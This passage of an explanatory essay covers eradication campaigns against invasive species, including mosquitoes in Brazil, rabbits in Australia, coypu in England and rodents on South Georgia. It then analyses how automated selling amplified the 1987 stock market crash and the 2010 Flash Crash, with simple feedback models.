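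Transport was the main technical obstacle. Staff had been mixing Paris green with a fine powder before sending it out, so they had to haul sacks of the mixture across roadless country. A visiting expert showed them that an inspector could instead mix the Paris green with soil or sand at the pool and throw it by hand. One man with a pail, a measuring spoon and a hammock could then work on foot for days. Other staff fumigated cars and trains leaving the infested area and treated a ten-mile belt around it. As the area shrank, workers moved inwards from the cleared edge.

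Staff found the last mosquito in November 1940 and kept searching for another 18 months. Soper's methods also worked in Egypt, where the same kind of mosquito had caused an epidemic that killed an estimated 130,000 people. The mosquito disappeared there in February 1945, seven months after routine use of Paris green began.

The insect bred in shallow sunlit pools and rested inside houses, which made it easier to eradicate. Genetic tests on museum specimens later showed that the Brazilian invader was *Anopheles arabiensis*, a species suited to dry country. Griffing and colleagues point out that it may have been unable to invade the wetter regions around the north-east, so Soper may have overestimated the danger to the rest of the continent. But reinvasion was a real danger. In 1943 live mosquitoes arrived on planes from Africa, and some turned up in houses near Natal airport.

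### Viruses against Australia's rabbits, 1950 and 1995

Scientists looked for a way to control Australia's rabbits that would spread by itself, because nobody could visit every burrow. In 1950 they released myxoma virus, which causes only a mild skin disease in its natural host, a South American rabbit. The released strain killed an estimated 99.8 per cent of the European rabbits it infected. Mosquitoes carried it across the rabbits' whole Australian range in five years, and rabbit numbers fell by more than 90 per cent.

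Within two years, slightly milder strains of the virus had taken over, although they still killed 90 to 99 per cent of infected rabbits, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Most later strains killed 60 to 95 per cent. The milder strains spread more because mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on living rabbits. If the sores become infectious on day 6, a strain that kills on day 10 has four days to spread, while one that kills on day 20 has fourteen. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that very mild strains also spread poorly, because the rabbit's immune system suppresses them. Strains of intermediate severity therefore spread best.

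The rabbits also evolved resistance. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues caught young wild rabbits after successive outbreaks and infected them with a standard strain. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, the share that died fell from about 90 per cent to about 25 per cent in seven years. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* notes that researchers needed increasingly virulent strains for such tests.

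*Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that virus samples from the 1990s caused immune collapse in laboratory rabbits, and that some killed faster than the original strain. The paper interprets this as the result of the virus adapting to resistant wild rabbits. Laboratory rabbits had not evolved resistance, so tests on them showed how dangerous the virus had become. This later history does not support the common use of myxomatosis as evidence that diseases become milder with time. In the wild, the rabbits' resistance partly offset the changes in the virus. Rabbits stayed below their old numbers but remained a serious pest, so the virus contained them at best.

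In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a second virus, rabbit calicivirus, in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia. The virus escaped from quarantine and reached the mainland by October, probably on flying insects. It killed about ten million rabbits in eight weeks, and the government approved its deliberate release in 1996. Rabbit numbers collapsed in dry regions but fell less in cooler, wetter ones, where a harmless related virus had already given many rabbits some immunity. The result was close to what the scientists had wanted, but the virus escaped before they had finished their trials, and nobody could have stopped it from spreading if the results had been bad.

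### A predatory snail on Moorea, 1977

On the Pacific island of Moorea, a similar attempt destroyed the species that most needed protection. People had brought the giant African snail to French Polynesia for food, and it was eating crops. To control it, officials in 1977 released the rosy wolfsnail, a predator from the south-eastern United States and Central America that follows other snails' slime trails.

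The wolfsnail ate Moorea's small native tree snails, of the genus *Partula*, which give birth to one young at a time and so could not replace their losses. By 1987, all seven of the island's *Partula* species were gone from the wild. There is little evidence that the wolfsnail controlled the giant snail. Biologists had taken some of the native snails into captivity before they disappeared from the wild, and zoos have been returning their descendants to the islands since 2015. In 2024, conservationists reported wild-born adults of one species on Moorea.

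Like the cane toad, and unlike most insects released against weeds, the wolfsnail ate far more than its target.

### Coypu in eastern England, 1962–1989

Coypu escaped from English fur farms in the 1930s and settled in the wetlands of East Anglia, where they ate crops and burrowed into river banks. In the first campaign against them, from 1962 to 1965, trappers started at the edge of the infested area and worked inwards in rings. A former member of the later research team recalls in WISEArchive's *A life with introduced animals* that the coypu kept breeding in the Broads, the wetlands at the centre, and moved out into areas already cleared. The trappers also left a few animals behind each time they moved on. They caught 40,000 coypu and numbers fell, but the winter of 1962–63 was exceptionally cold, so it was unclear at the time whether trapping or frost had caused the decline. Numbers later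 recovered.

The second campaign against coypus in Britain began in 1981, after much more research. *The Eradication of Coypus from Britain* (Baker, 2013) describes a laboratory whose staff dissected over 30,000 carcasses, then used the results to reconstruct the population and predict how many trappers it would take to eliminate it. They also cleared a 30 km stretch of river to show that cage traps alone were enough. Twenty-four trappers then worked across the region while the laboratory checked their progress and found, for example, that traps on rafts caught 50 per cent more coypus than traps on land.

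The trappers had a reason to leave some coypu alive, because they would lose their jobs if they caught them all. The organisers therefore offered a bonus of up to three years' pay for finishing within six years, which would shrink if the work took longer. Cold winters helped again, and the population fell from about 6,000 adults in 1981 to close to zero by spring 1987.

When the agriculture minister ended the campaign in January 1989, he told Parliament that nobody could be certain the coypu was extinct in Britain (Hansard, 1989). That November, a member of the public reported a coypu, field staff confirmed it with a camera on a baited raft, and an old adult was later caught about four miles away.

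The English campaign against coypu cost about €5 million at 2000 prices. Panzacchi, Bertolino and colleagues (2007), in *Population control of coypu Myocastor coypus in Italy compared to eradication*, contrast this with Italy, where coypu cost more than €14 million between 1995 and 2000 alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair because €11.6 million of the Italian total was damage, whereas the English figure covers only the campaign. Italy spent €2.6 million removing 220,688 coypu, six times as many as the English trappers caught, but the animals were still spreading, and their annual cost had reached almost €3.8 million by 2000.

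The difference was partly due to how intensively coypu were removed. Italy removed 1.2 per square kilometre a year, compared with 2.6 in East Anglia in 1981. Immigration also contributed. Hunters eradicated an isolated population at Lake Trasimeno, while a similar effort in a wetland connected to the Po delta had no effect because new animals kept arriving.

### Why the last few animals cost the most

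A trap catches fewer animals when there are fewer to catch. If $N$ is the number of animals, $r$ their yearly growth rate, $E$ the trapping effort and $q$ the fraction of the population that one unit of effort removes in a year, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (r - qE)\,N$$

The population shrinks only if the removal rate per animal, $qE$, is greater than the growth rate per animal, $r$. Constant effort then halves the population at regular intervals, so going from two animals to one takes as much effort as going from 6,000 to 3,000.

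Reducing 6,000 coypu to one takes between 12 and 13 halvings. If these are spread evenly over six years, each takes a team of 24 trappers nearly six months, or about 11.5 trapper-years. The first halving removes about 260 animals per trapper-year, while the last takes the full 11.5 trapper-years to remove a single animal. On this simplified account, the team achieves a 90 per cent reduction with about a quarter of its effort and spends the rest on the final tenth. If it stops at 90 per cent and the surviving population grows at $r = 1$ per year, the population returns to its original size in a little over two years.

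Real campaigns fit this pattern fairly well. Robertson and colleagues examined 15 large programmes in Britain, Ireland and Belgium and found that area predicted the effort required, while the number of animals removed did not significantly improve the prediction. The table lists some of their larger cases, with rates calculated from their data. All but the last succeeded.

| Campaign | Area (km²) | Animals removed | Trapper-years per 100 km² | Animals per trapper-year |
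|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coypu, East Anglia, 1981–89 | 19,210 | 34,822 | 1.0 | 181 |
| Grey squirrels, Anglesey, 1998–2013 | 710 | 6,397 | 4.2 | 213 |
| Muskrats, Shropshire, 1932–35 | 1,813 | 3,052 | 3.4 | 50 |
| Muskrats, Scotland, 1932–37 | 2,815 | 1,248 | 1.3 | 35 |
| Mink, Harris and Lewis, 2007–13 | 2,611 | 1,514 | 3.0 | 19 |
| Porcupines, Devon, to 1979 | 280 | 6 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Mink, Great Britain, 1964–69 | 184,000 | about 5,000 | 0.04 | 65 |

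The successful campaigns differ by a factor of about 300 in animals caught per trapper-year, but only by a factor of about four in effort per unit of area. Removing six porcupines took nine trapper-years because the trappers had to search 280 square kilometres. Effort per unit of area looks low for coypu partly because Robertson and colleagues drew a line around the outermost sightings, which included a lot of dry land. Panzacchi and colleagues estimated that the trapping organisation covered 5,379 square kilometres, which gives 3.6 trapper-years per 100 square kilometres. The failed mink campaign caught plenty of animals but had far too few trappers for the area it covered.

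Doubling the area lowers the cost per square kilometre by roughly 10 per cent, so 100 times the area costs about 50 times as much. An invasion front moving at constant speed covers an area proportional to the square of the time elapsed, so waiting ten times as long multiplies the cost by about 50. *The Economic Cost of Invasive Non-Native Species on Great Britain* reports an even steeper increase, with control costs rising exponentially as invasions progressed in five case studies, including coypu.

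The largest area from which a species can be eradicated depends on the species. *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?* (Rejmánek and Pitcairn, 2002) examined 53 weed infestations in California. Professional teams could usually eradicate those smaller than a hectare. They had eradicated about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000. Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success very unlikely above 1,000 hectares, or 10 square kilometres, with realistic resources. The coypu campaign covered hundreds of times that area, but coypu, unlike weeds, do not leave seeds in the soil that can sprout years later.

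Eradication has the best record on islands. The 2023 assessment of invasive species by IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity, counted 1,550 eradication attempts on 998 islands over the past century, 88 per cent of which succeeded. It found that eradication worked best on small, slow-spreading populations in isolated places, and few mainland invasions fit that description. Robertson and colleagues report that 12 of their 15 large programmes succeeded, or 80 per cent. However, people tend to attempt eradication where they expect it to work, and three of the 12 depended on continued trapping to keep neighbouring animals out.

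### Macquarie Island and South Georgia

Even on an island, removing one introduced species can increase the damage done by another. Australia's Macquarie Island, halfway between Tasmania and Antarctica, had introduced cats, rabbits, rats and mice. The cats killed seabirds, so wildlife managers eradicated them, killing the last one in 2000. Bergstrom and colleagues (2009) reported in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* that rabbit numbers then soared without cats to hunt them. Satellite images showed that vegetation changed across more than a third of the island between 2000 and 2007.

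Dowding and colleagues replied the same year that Bergstrom and colleagues had exaggerated the cats' influence. They thought the declining effect of myxoma virus, which managers had been using on Macquarie since 1978, better explained the increase in rabbits. Bergstrom and colleagues defended their account. The virus lost its effect at around the time the cats disappeared, so researchers can't cleanly separate the two causes using the island's history alone. In either case, the managers had weakened or lost two checks on the rabbits before they had a way to remove the rabbits themselves.

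The authorities then tried to eradicate the three remaining species, rabbits, rats and mice, at the same time, at a cost of about A$25 million. Calicivirus killed many of the rabbits first, then helicopters dropped poison bait, and hunters with dogs tracked down the survivors. They declared the island free of all three species in 2014, and the vegetation has grown back strongly.

The operation on South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, was much larger. Rats and mice had arrived with sealers and whalers and had eaten the eggs and chicks of ground-nesting birds for two centuries. The South Georgia Heritage Trust, a small charity, ran the operation, which treated 1,087 square kilometres, cost about £10 million and took a decade, including planning and checks.

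The charity could manage this because the island's large glaciers, which rodents cannot cross, had divided them into many separate populations. This let the team clear one area, check the results and return in a later season for the next, as Martin and Richardson explain in *Rodent eradication scaled up*. But the glaciers were retreating fast, and a longer delay would have let the populations merge. A trial in 2011 covered 128 square kilometres, and the rats in that area disappeared within a week, according to The Conversation's *The birdlife of South Georgia is handed another chance*.

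Poisoning from the air avoids much of the rising cost per animal that trappers face, because helicopters can reach every rodent in an area in one operation. However, the team could not see whether any rodents had survived, so it had to wait for possible survivors to breed and then search with dogs and detection devices before the charity declared success in May 2018. The bait also killed birds from seven of the island's 30 breeding species, though all appeared to have recovered within five years, according to ACAP's *Ridding an island of rats and mice in the South Atlantic*.

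Mike Richardson, who headed the project, told the BBC that a single pregnant rat could start the cycle again. Dog teams therefore search visiting ships. The island government's *Annual Biosecurity Review 25/26 and release of new Standard Operating Procedures* reports 82 searches between June 2025 and May 2026. The dogs smelled traces of rodents several times but found no live ones.

### Cane toads and New Zealand's predators in 2026

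The current aim of cane toad control in Australia is to keep the toad out of the Pilbara, a dry north-western region it could otherwise reach by 2041. Nobody is seriously trying to eradicate it from the country. According to Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026), toads could occupy three quarters of the Pilbara and threaten 25 native species, and removing them afterwards would be virtually impossible.

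Cane toads are likely to approach the Pilbara through a narrow coastal corridor where, in the dry season, they depend on water that farmers provide for cattle. The plan is to cut off their access to that water along a 150 km stretch. In Scientific Frontline's *New study reveals devastating impact of cane toads approaching the Pilbara* (2025), Ben Phillips, a biologist who studied the evolution of the toads' speed, compares this barrier to a firebreak. The toads have already reached the western Kimberley, to the north, and landholders are mapping and managing water points, according to Rangelands NRM's *Toad Containment Zone*. The barrier would have to work every dry season, and one neglected cattle trough could let toads establish themselves inside it.

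Explore Parks WA's *Protecting Kimberley wildlife from the cane toad invasion* (2026) describes how conservationists are trying to help native predators survive in areas the toads are invading. They feed the predators very young toads, which contain enough poison to cause nausea but too little to kill, so the predators learn to avoid the adults. This may save some populations of lizards and marsupials, but it does not remove the toads.

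In 2016 New Zealand's government promised to rid the country of rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and in March 2026 it added feral cats. By June 2025, projects were suppressing predators on more than 2.5 million hectares, according to the Department of Conservation's *Review of progress against the PF 2025 goals*. That is a little under a tenth of the country, and suppression has to continue indefinitely. Meanwhile, the government decided to close the state company that funded large eradication projects and pass its work to the department, which it said would save about NZ$12 million.

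In a March 2026 survey of 1,231 people, 79 per cent supported the goal, but only 26 per cent were confident that the country would meet it, up from 20 per cent in 2024, according to Predator Free NZ's *Regional fact sheets 2026* (2026).

Even a small island cleared of predators needs constant attention. Ulva Island, off New Zealand's southern coast, has been officially predator-free since 1997, but in January 2026 a trap there caught a young female rat. RNZ's *13-year-old rodent sniffer dog back on the job* (2026) reports that the response involved more than 300 traps, 50 cameras and a semi-retired detection dog. After two months without a sign of rats, staff detected at least two more.

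## Automated selling and the market crashes of 1987 and 2010

On 19 October 1987 and 6 May 2010, anyone watching share prices could see within minutes that something was wrong. On both days, investors were following selling rules they had chosen in advance, and the rules called for more sales as the market fell.

### How portfolio insurance worked

Pension funds in the 1980s wanted to profit from rising share prices without risking large losses. They could do this by buying put options, which give the owner the right to sell at a fixed price by a set date. Puts were expensive, so the firm Leland, O'Brien and Rubinstein sold the largest funds a cheaper substitute, which its founders called portfolio insurance. *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, from stories.finance, explains that the firm used an algorithm to work out how a fund could copy a put by trading shares or futures.

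Suppose a share index stands at 100 and moves up or down by 10 in each of two periods, and cash earns no interest. A fund has 105 and wants to finish with at least 100 while still gaining if the index rises. It buys half a unit of the index for 50 and keeps 55 in cash.

If the index falls to 90, the half unit is worth 45 and the fund has 100 in total. It sells the half unit and holds only cash, so a further fall cannot reduce its value. If the index rises to 110, the half unit is worth 55 and the fund has 110. It spends its cash on another half unit, and its full unit will be worth either 120 or 100 at the end. The fund gets the same result as buying one unit of the index and a put with a fixed price of 100, but only because it sells after a fall and buys after a rise. With smaller and more frequent price moves, it would sell a little after every fall.

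The method depends on being able to trade at each price along the way. If the index drops from 100 to 80 before the fund can sell at 90, the half unit is worth 40 and the fund has only 95. Rubinstein (1988) wrote in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* that the 1987 crash undermined two preconditions of every such program, continuous prices and low trading costs. Most programs still kept their clients above the promised minimum, but many performed worse than expected.

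The example also assumes that the fund's own trades do not move the price. That is reasonable for one small fund, but by October 1987 portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. These figures come from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash under the investment banker Nicholas Brady. It also found that pension funds had typically bought more shares when they adopted portfolio insurance, because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

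According to the task force, a typical program sold more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after a 10 per cent fall in the market. On $60 billion of shares, that is about $1.2 billion of sales for every 1 per cent fall. Suppose those sales push prices down by a further fraction $g$ of 1 per cent, which causes more sales, and so on. The total fall, in per cent, is then

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

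The loop doubles the original fall if $g$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if $g$ is 0.9. If $g$ reaches 1, the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it. The value of $g$ depends on how many other people are willing to buy, so it can rise during a crash as buyers withdraw.

### October 1987

Two pieces of news started the decline on Wednesday 14 October. The US trade deficit was larger than expected, which raised interest rates, and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers, which lowered the share prices of takeover candidates. Over three days, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by more than 250 points from about 2,500.

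Portfolio insurers mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. Selling them has much the same effect as selling a basket of shares, but is quicker and cheaper. The main futures market was in Chicago and the main stock exchange was in New York. When heavy selling made futures cheap compared with shares, traders called index arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which spread the fall in prices from Chicago to New York.

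By Friday evening, the insurers' formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that this selling was coming, so some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. A few mutual funds, which pool the money of many small investors, also had to raise cash to cover customer withdrawals.

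On Monday 19 October, the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. One institution sold 13 baskets of shares, each worth just under $100 million, before stopping at about 2 p.m. Around then, delays in the New York exchange's automated order system led many arbitrageurs to stop trading. They had been selling shares in New York and buying futures in Chicago, so their withdrawal briefly helped share prices but let futures fall far below the value of the underlying shares. The gap frightened potential buyers of shares, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

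Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures that day, more than 40 per cent of the volume excluding trades that floor traders made for themselves. They also sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of almost $21 billion sold on the New York exchange. Together, these sales were about a seventh of the $41 billion traded in the two markets. They were only a small part of the $20 billion to $30 billion of sales that the task force estimated the insurers' formulas required over the few days of the crash.

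The financial system came closest to breaking down on Tuesday. Before the market opened, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promised to supply the system with cash, and prices rose at first. Insurers then resumed selling, and futures fell 27 per cent between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. Rumours spread that clearinghouses, the institutions that guarantee trades, were about to fail, and two investment banks waited until late in the afternoon for payments totalling about $1.5 billion.

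At 12:15 the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading, which cut most portfolio insurers off from the market. The Dow gained 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 points in the half hour after futures trading resumed. This suggests that the insurers' selling was holding prices down, although the suspension also removed the frightening gap between futures and share prices, as well as the option of buying futures instead of shares. A more lasting recovery began at about 2 p.m., as large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. The Dow closed 102 points up, and by evening the announced buybacks exceeded $6 billion.

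### How much portfolio insurance contributed

The view that the crash was a cascade of this kind is perhaps the most widely held, according to the Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993). In *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash*, Baigent and Massaro (2005) argue that portfolio insurance is the only plausible explanation for the order and size of events. Leland, who devised portfolio insurance, told the South China Morning Post in *Still a believer* that he had gone from "somewhat of a hero to somewhat of a goat".

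The main difficulty for the cascade theory is that portfolio insurers accounted for only about a seventh of trading. They were still the largest net sellers in the task force's sample of large institutions, selling $1.7 billion of shares in New York on 19 October and buying only $0.4 billion. Mutual funds sold more, at $2.2 billion, but bought $1.9 billion.

A falling price can also persuade people to sell when they do not know why it is falling. The economist Merton Miller, quoted in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, reported a view that investors could not tell portfolio insurers' sales from sales by people who knew something. The insurers' sales reflected no new information about companies. Miller suggested that buyers might have arrived sooner if insurers had announced their sales in advance. If this view is right, the insurers' influence could have been much greater than their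 share of trading. But that influence is hard to measure, because it includes sales by people who had never used portfolio insurance.

Foreign markets provide mixed evidence. London had fallen 10 per cent by midday on Monday, before New York opened. Part of that was a delayed response to New York's fall on Friday, when a storm had closed the London market, but the rest might suggest a worldwide change of mood. Tokyo fell only 2.5 per cent before New York opened on Monday, and its steep fall came afterwards. The timing suggests that much of the decline spread from the United States, but it does not explain why US prices fell so far.

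Six months after the crash, Leland and Rubinstein wrote in *Comments on the Market Crash* that two theories were plausible, a market panic and sales by a few large traders. They thought some evidence was hard to reconcile with either. Both theories conflict with the standard model of markets, and Leland and Rubinstein argued for models in which only a limited pool of investors can buy at any moment. They had an obvious interest in the answer, but the task force's account also fits a mixed explanation, in which news started the fall, portfolio insurance amplified it, and other traders amplified it further because they expected the insurers to keep selling. It seems too strong to call portfolio insurance the only plausible cause, and nobody can test how much smaller the crash would have been without it.

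### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

By 2010 trading was almost entirely electronic. The most actively traded US share-index future was the E-mini, which follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000.

Shares had been falling since the morning, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern Time, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect an existing portfolio against further losses. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

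The table gives the main events that followed. Its times and figures come from *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) by CME Group, which runs the E-mini market; *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* by Schapiro (2010); and the official staff report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017). Mary Schapiro chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading.

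| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's program starts selling |
| 2:42 | The Dow is 3.9 per cent below the previous day's close |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low and trading pauses |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes and the price begins to recover |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, 9.2 per cent below the previous close |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
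| 3:00 | The Dow is 4.3 per cent below the previous close |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |
| 4:00 | The Dow closes 3.2 per cent down |

The program's first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds or less, and arbitrageurs who bought E-minis while selling shares. By 2:45:28, however, buy orders in the E-mini market had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts and was still running.

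An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Some sell orders, called stop orders, take effect only when the price falls to a set level, so one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. CME's system blocked all trades when it detected that stop orders were about to push the price more than six index points, or about half a per cent, beyond the current level. People could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading restarted with an auction like the one that opens each day, and the price started to rise.

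Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them to attract buyers, but orders went to other exchanges that had fewer buyers. Some professional traders had stopped quoting or had left only "stub quotes", offers to buy at a price such as one cent that they never expected anyone to accept. An order to sell at the best available price could be filled even at one cent if there was no better offer. Schapiro thought that human traders would probably have prevented such sales, but the automated systems carried them out as programmed. Apple shares also briefly traded at almost $100,000.

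More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Exchange-traded funds hold a basket of assets and trade like ordinary shares. More than a quarter of them temporarily lost over half their market price, even though their managers noticed nothing unusual in running the funds.

### Why the seller sped up

Waddell & Reed's program used trading volume to decide how quickly it could sell. This makes sense if high volume means that there are many willing buyers, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts to one another. Let $S_t$ be the number of contracts the program sells in minute $t$, and $B$ the number that others would trade each minute without it. Suppose that each contract it sells changes hands another $h$ times within the minute. Total volume is then $B + (1+h)S_t$, and in the next minute the program sells 9 per cent of that:

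$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,[B + (1+h)S_t]$$

The table shows the result for $B$ = 15,000, which is close to the actual volume per minute when the program began.

| Resales per contract ($h$) | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,350 | 1,472 | 1,482 | 1,483 | 1,484 |
| 5 | 1,350 | 2,079 | 2,473 | 2,685 | 2,800 |
| 11 | 1,350 | 2,808 | 4,383 | 6,083 | 7,920 |

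With no resales, the program's pace settles at just under 1,500 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract, the pace almost doubles, although no new buyer has appeared. Above about ten resales per contract, $0.09(1+h)$ exceeds 1 and the pace keeps rising until the program runs out of contracts to sell.

According to CME's volume figures, the program's target more than tripled while the price was falling. Nine per cent of an average minute's volume was about 1,300 contracts between 2:30 and 2:35, 2,900 in the next five minutes and 4,500 in the five minutes after that. Resales were only part of the reason, since arbitrageurs and worried investors were also trading more, but the program responded the same way to volume from any source.

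Waddell & Reed denied that its sale was disruptive. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said that 75,000 contracts were only about 1 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily. In a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME likewise said that the order accounted for less than 9 per cent of volume while the program was running, and that it was a legitimate hedge.

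These percentages are accurate but don't show how many contracts other traders were willing to keep. If ten traders pass one contract around, they create ten trades, but only one of them ends up holding it. Waddell & Reed needed buyers who would hold 75,000 contracts, so the relevant comparison is between the size of its order and the number of contracts those buyers could hold.

### The fast traders behaved as usual

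Kirilenko and colleagues measured part of that capacity. Their data covered every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May 2010 and identified the accounts on each side. More than 15,000 accounts traded. They looked for intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any time. They classified accounts by their behaviour on 3 to 5 May, so that trading during the crash could not affect the labels. They called the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the others, nearly 200 on a typical day, "Market Makers".

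Over the four days, the High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Traders outside the two groups, probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time, bought most of the difference.

The 16 fast accounts nevertheless made up 29 per cent of trading volume on 6 May. If their share was similar between 2:40 and 2:45, they bought about 70,000 contracts and sold about as many in those five minutes, while holding at most a few thousand. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

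Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in the fast traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second, to see whether the traders had changed their behaviour. They detected no difference in this relationship between the fall and the previous days. The High Frequency Traders still bought just before small price rises, sold just before small falls and got rid of whatever they had bought. The Market Makers' pattern did change, which fits the idea that ordinary intermediaries pull back when they cannot take on more risk.

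The data include only completed trades and would not show that a trader had cancelled all their buy orders at 2:44. Disappearing buy orders were a central part of the crash, so the result doesn't show that the fast traders' orders were as helpful as usual. It does weaken the idea that their programs malfunctioned. On a normal day, reselling within seconds works because another buyer soon arrives, but on 6 May the next buyer was often another fast trader who also aimed to resell within seconds.

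### When arbitrage between markets broke down

Arbitrage normally gives a large seller access to buyers in several markets. If E-minis become cheaper than a fund that holds the same shares, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell the fund, so the fund's buyers indirectly absorb some of the selling. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen present evidence, which they describe as suggestive, that this link broke down during the crash. Waddell & Reed then had to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone, which can be extremely costly for a large seller.

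Something similar had happened on the afternoon of 19 October 1987, when arbitrageurs stopped trading and futures prices fell below share prices. In both crashes, arbitrage seems to have spread the fall from futures to shares while it worked, but also to have brought buyers from the stock market into futures. When it failed, each market had fewer buyers and its prices were harder to interpret.

### Sarao and the question of malice

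This account of the Flash Crash, as the events of 6 May became known, does not depend on anyone having intended harm. In 2015, however, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He placed large sell orders slightly above the market price, where they would probably not trade but would make it look as though many people wanted to sell.

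The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and the Department of Justice alleged that this activity contributed materially to the crash. Their experts argued that large imbalances between buy and sell orders significantly affect later prices, even when the orders are well away from the current price. On this view, Sarao's orders helped weaken a market already under strain.

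Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested whether Sarao's spoofing caused the crash, using records of E-mini orders timed to the thousandth of a second, including orders that never traded. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had built up in the hour before the crash, as the allegations implied. But across a sample of days, such imbalances between sell and buy orders had little or no relationship with later prices, and any effect they found was tiny. They concluded that Sarao's spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the state of the market and the way Waddell & Reed sold were enough to explain it.

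They could not rule out that some trading programs were looking for these distant imbalances and left the market because of them. Nobody outside the trading firms knows how all the programs worked. A statistical relationship measured on ordinary days may also not hold when a market is about to fail. Still, anyone who accepts the government's theory has to explain why one fairly small trader's orders had such a large effect that afternoon. Sarao's guilty plea confirms that he was spoofing but doesn't show what caused the crash.

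If Aldrich and colleagues are right, the crash would have gone much the same way without Sarao, so it counts as a loss of control without malice. The case is less clear if the government is right. Sarao meant to deceive other traders, but Aldrich and colleagues argue that no one could have foreseen that this would cause a crash. Even if his orders caused the crash, they did so much damage only because of how other people's programs responded to a falling market.

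### Why prices could return

The companies were essentially the same at 3 p.m. as at 2:30. Accenture still had its staff and clients when its shares traded at one cent. A share price can return to its old level as soon as someone is willing to pay it, whereas the collapse in Lake Victoria's cichlid numbers meant the fish were gone. Low prices also attract buyers, which creates a balancing loop if those buyers have the money and trust what they are seeing.

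There were plenty of such buyers on 6 May, but they could not all respond within seconds. The five-second pause gave them and their programs time to place orders. Its timing makes it a natural explanation for the recovery, but Aldrich and colleagues proposed another. Some reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been reaching investors later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling them as late, and the recovery began almost immediately. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary for the reports to be corrected.

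The time of day also helped in 2010. Prices had stabilised an hour before the close, so mutual funds could calculate their values as usual. In 1987, funds had to pay departing customers at Friday's closing prices, which added to Monday's selling.

Exchanges could also undo some of the damage because they had a record of every trade. In 286 securities, they cancelled share trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the last price before 2:40. CME reported that many share trades had still not settled four days later, meaning that the shares had not yet been exchanged for money. But the threshold was arbitrary for the people affected, since an investor whose shares sold for 59 per cent less than their earlier price had to accept the loss, while one who lost 61 per cent got the shares back. CME cancelled no E-mini trades.

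Five days after the crash, Schapiro told Congress that the SEC could not identify a single cause, and that its staff had to examine more than 17 million share trades from one hour. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the two agencies released their findings on 30 September, almost five months after a fall and rebound that had lasted little more than half an hour.

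The 2010 crash counts as recovered by that afternoon, except for the losses of people who had sold at low prices in trades the exchanges did not cancel. The Dow did not fall far enough to trigger the circuit breakers, rules adopted after 1987 that automatically pause trading across the market.

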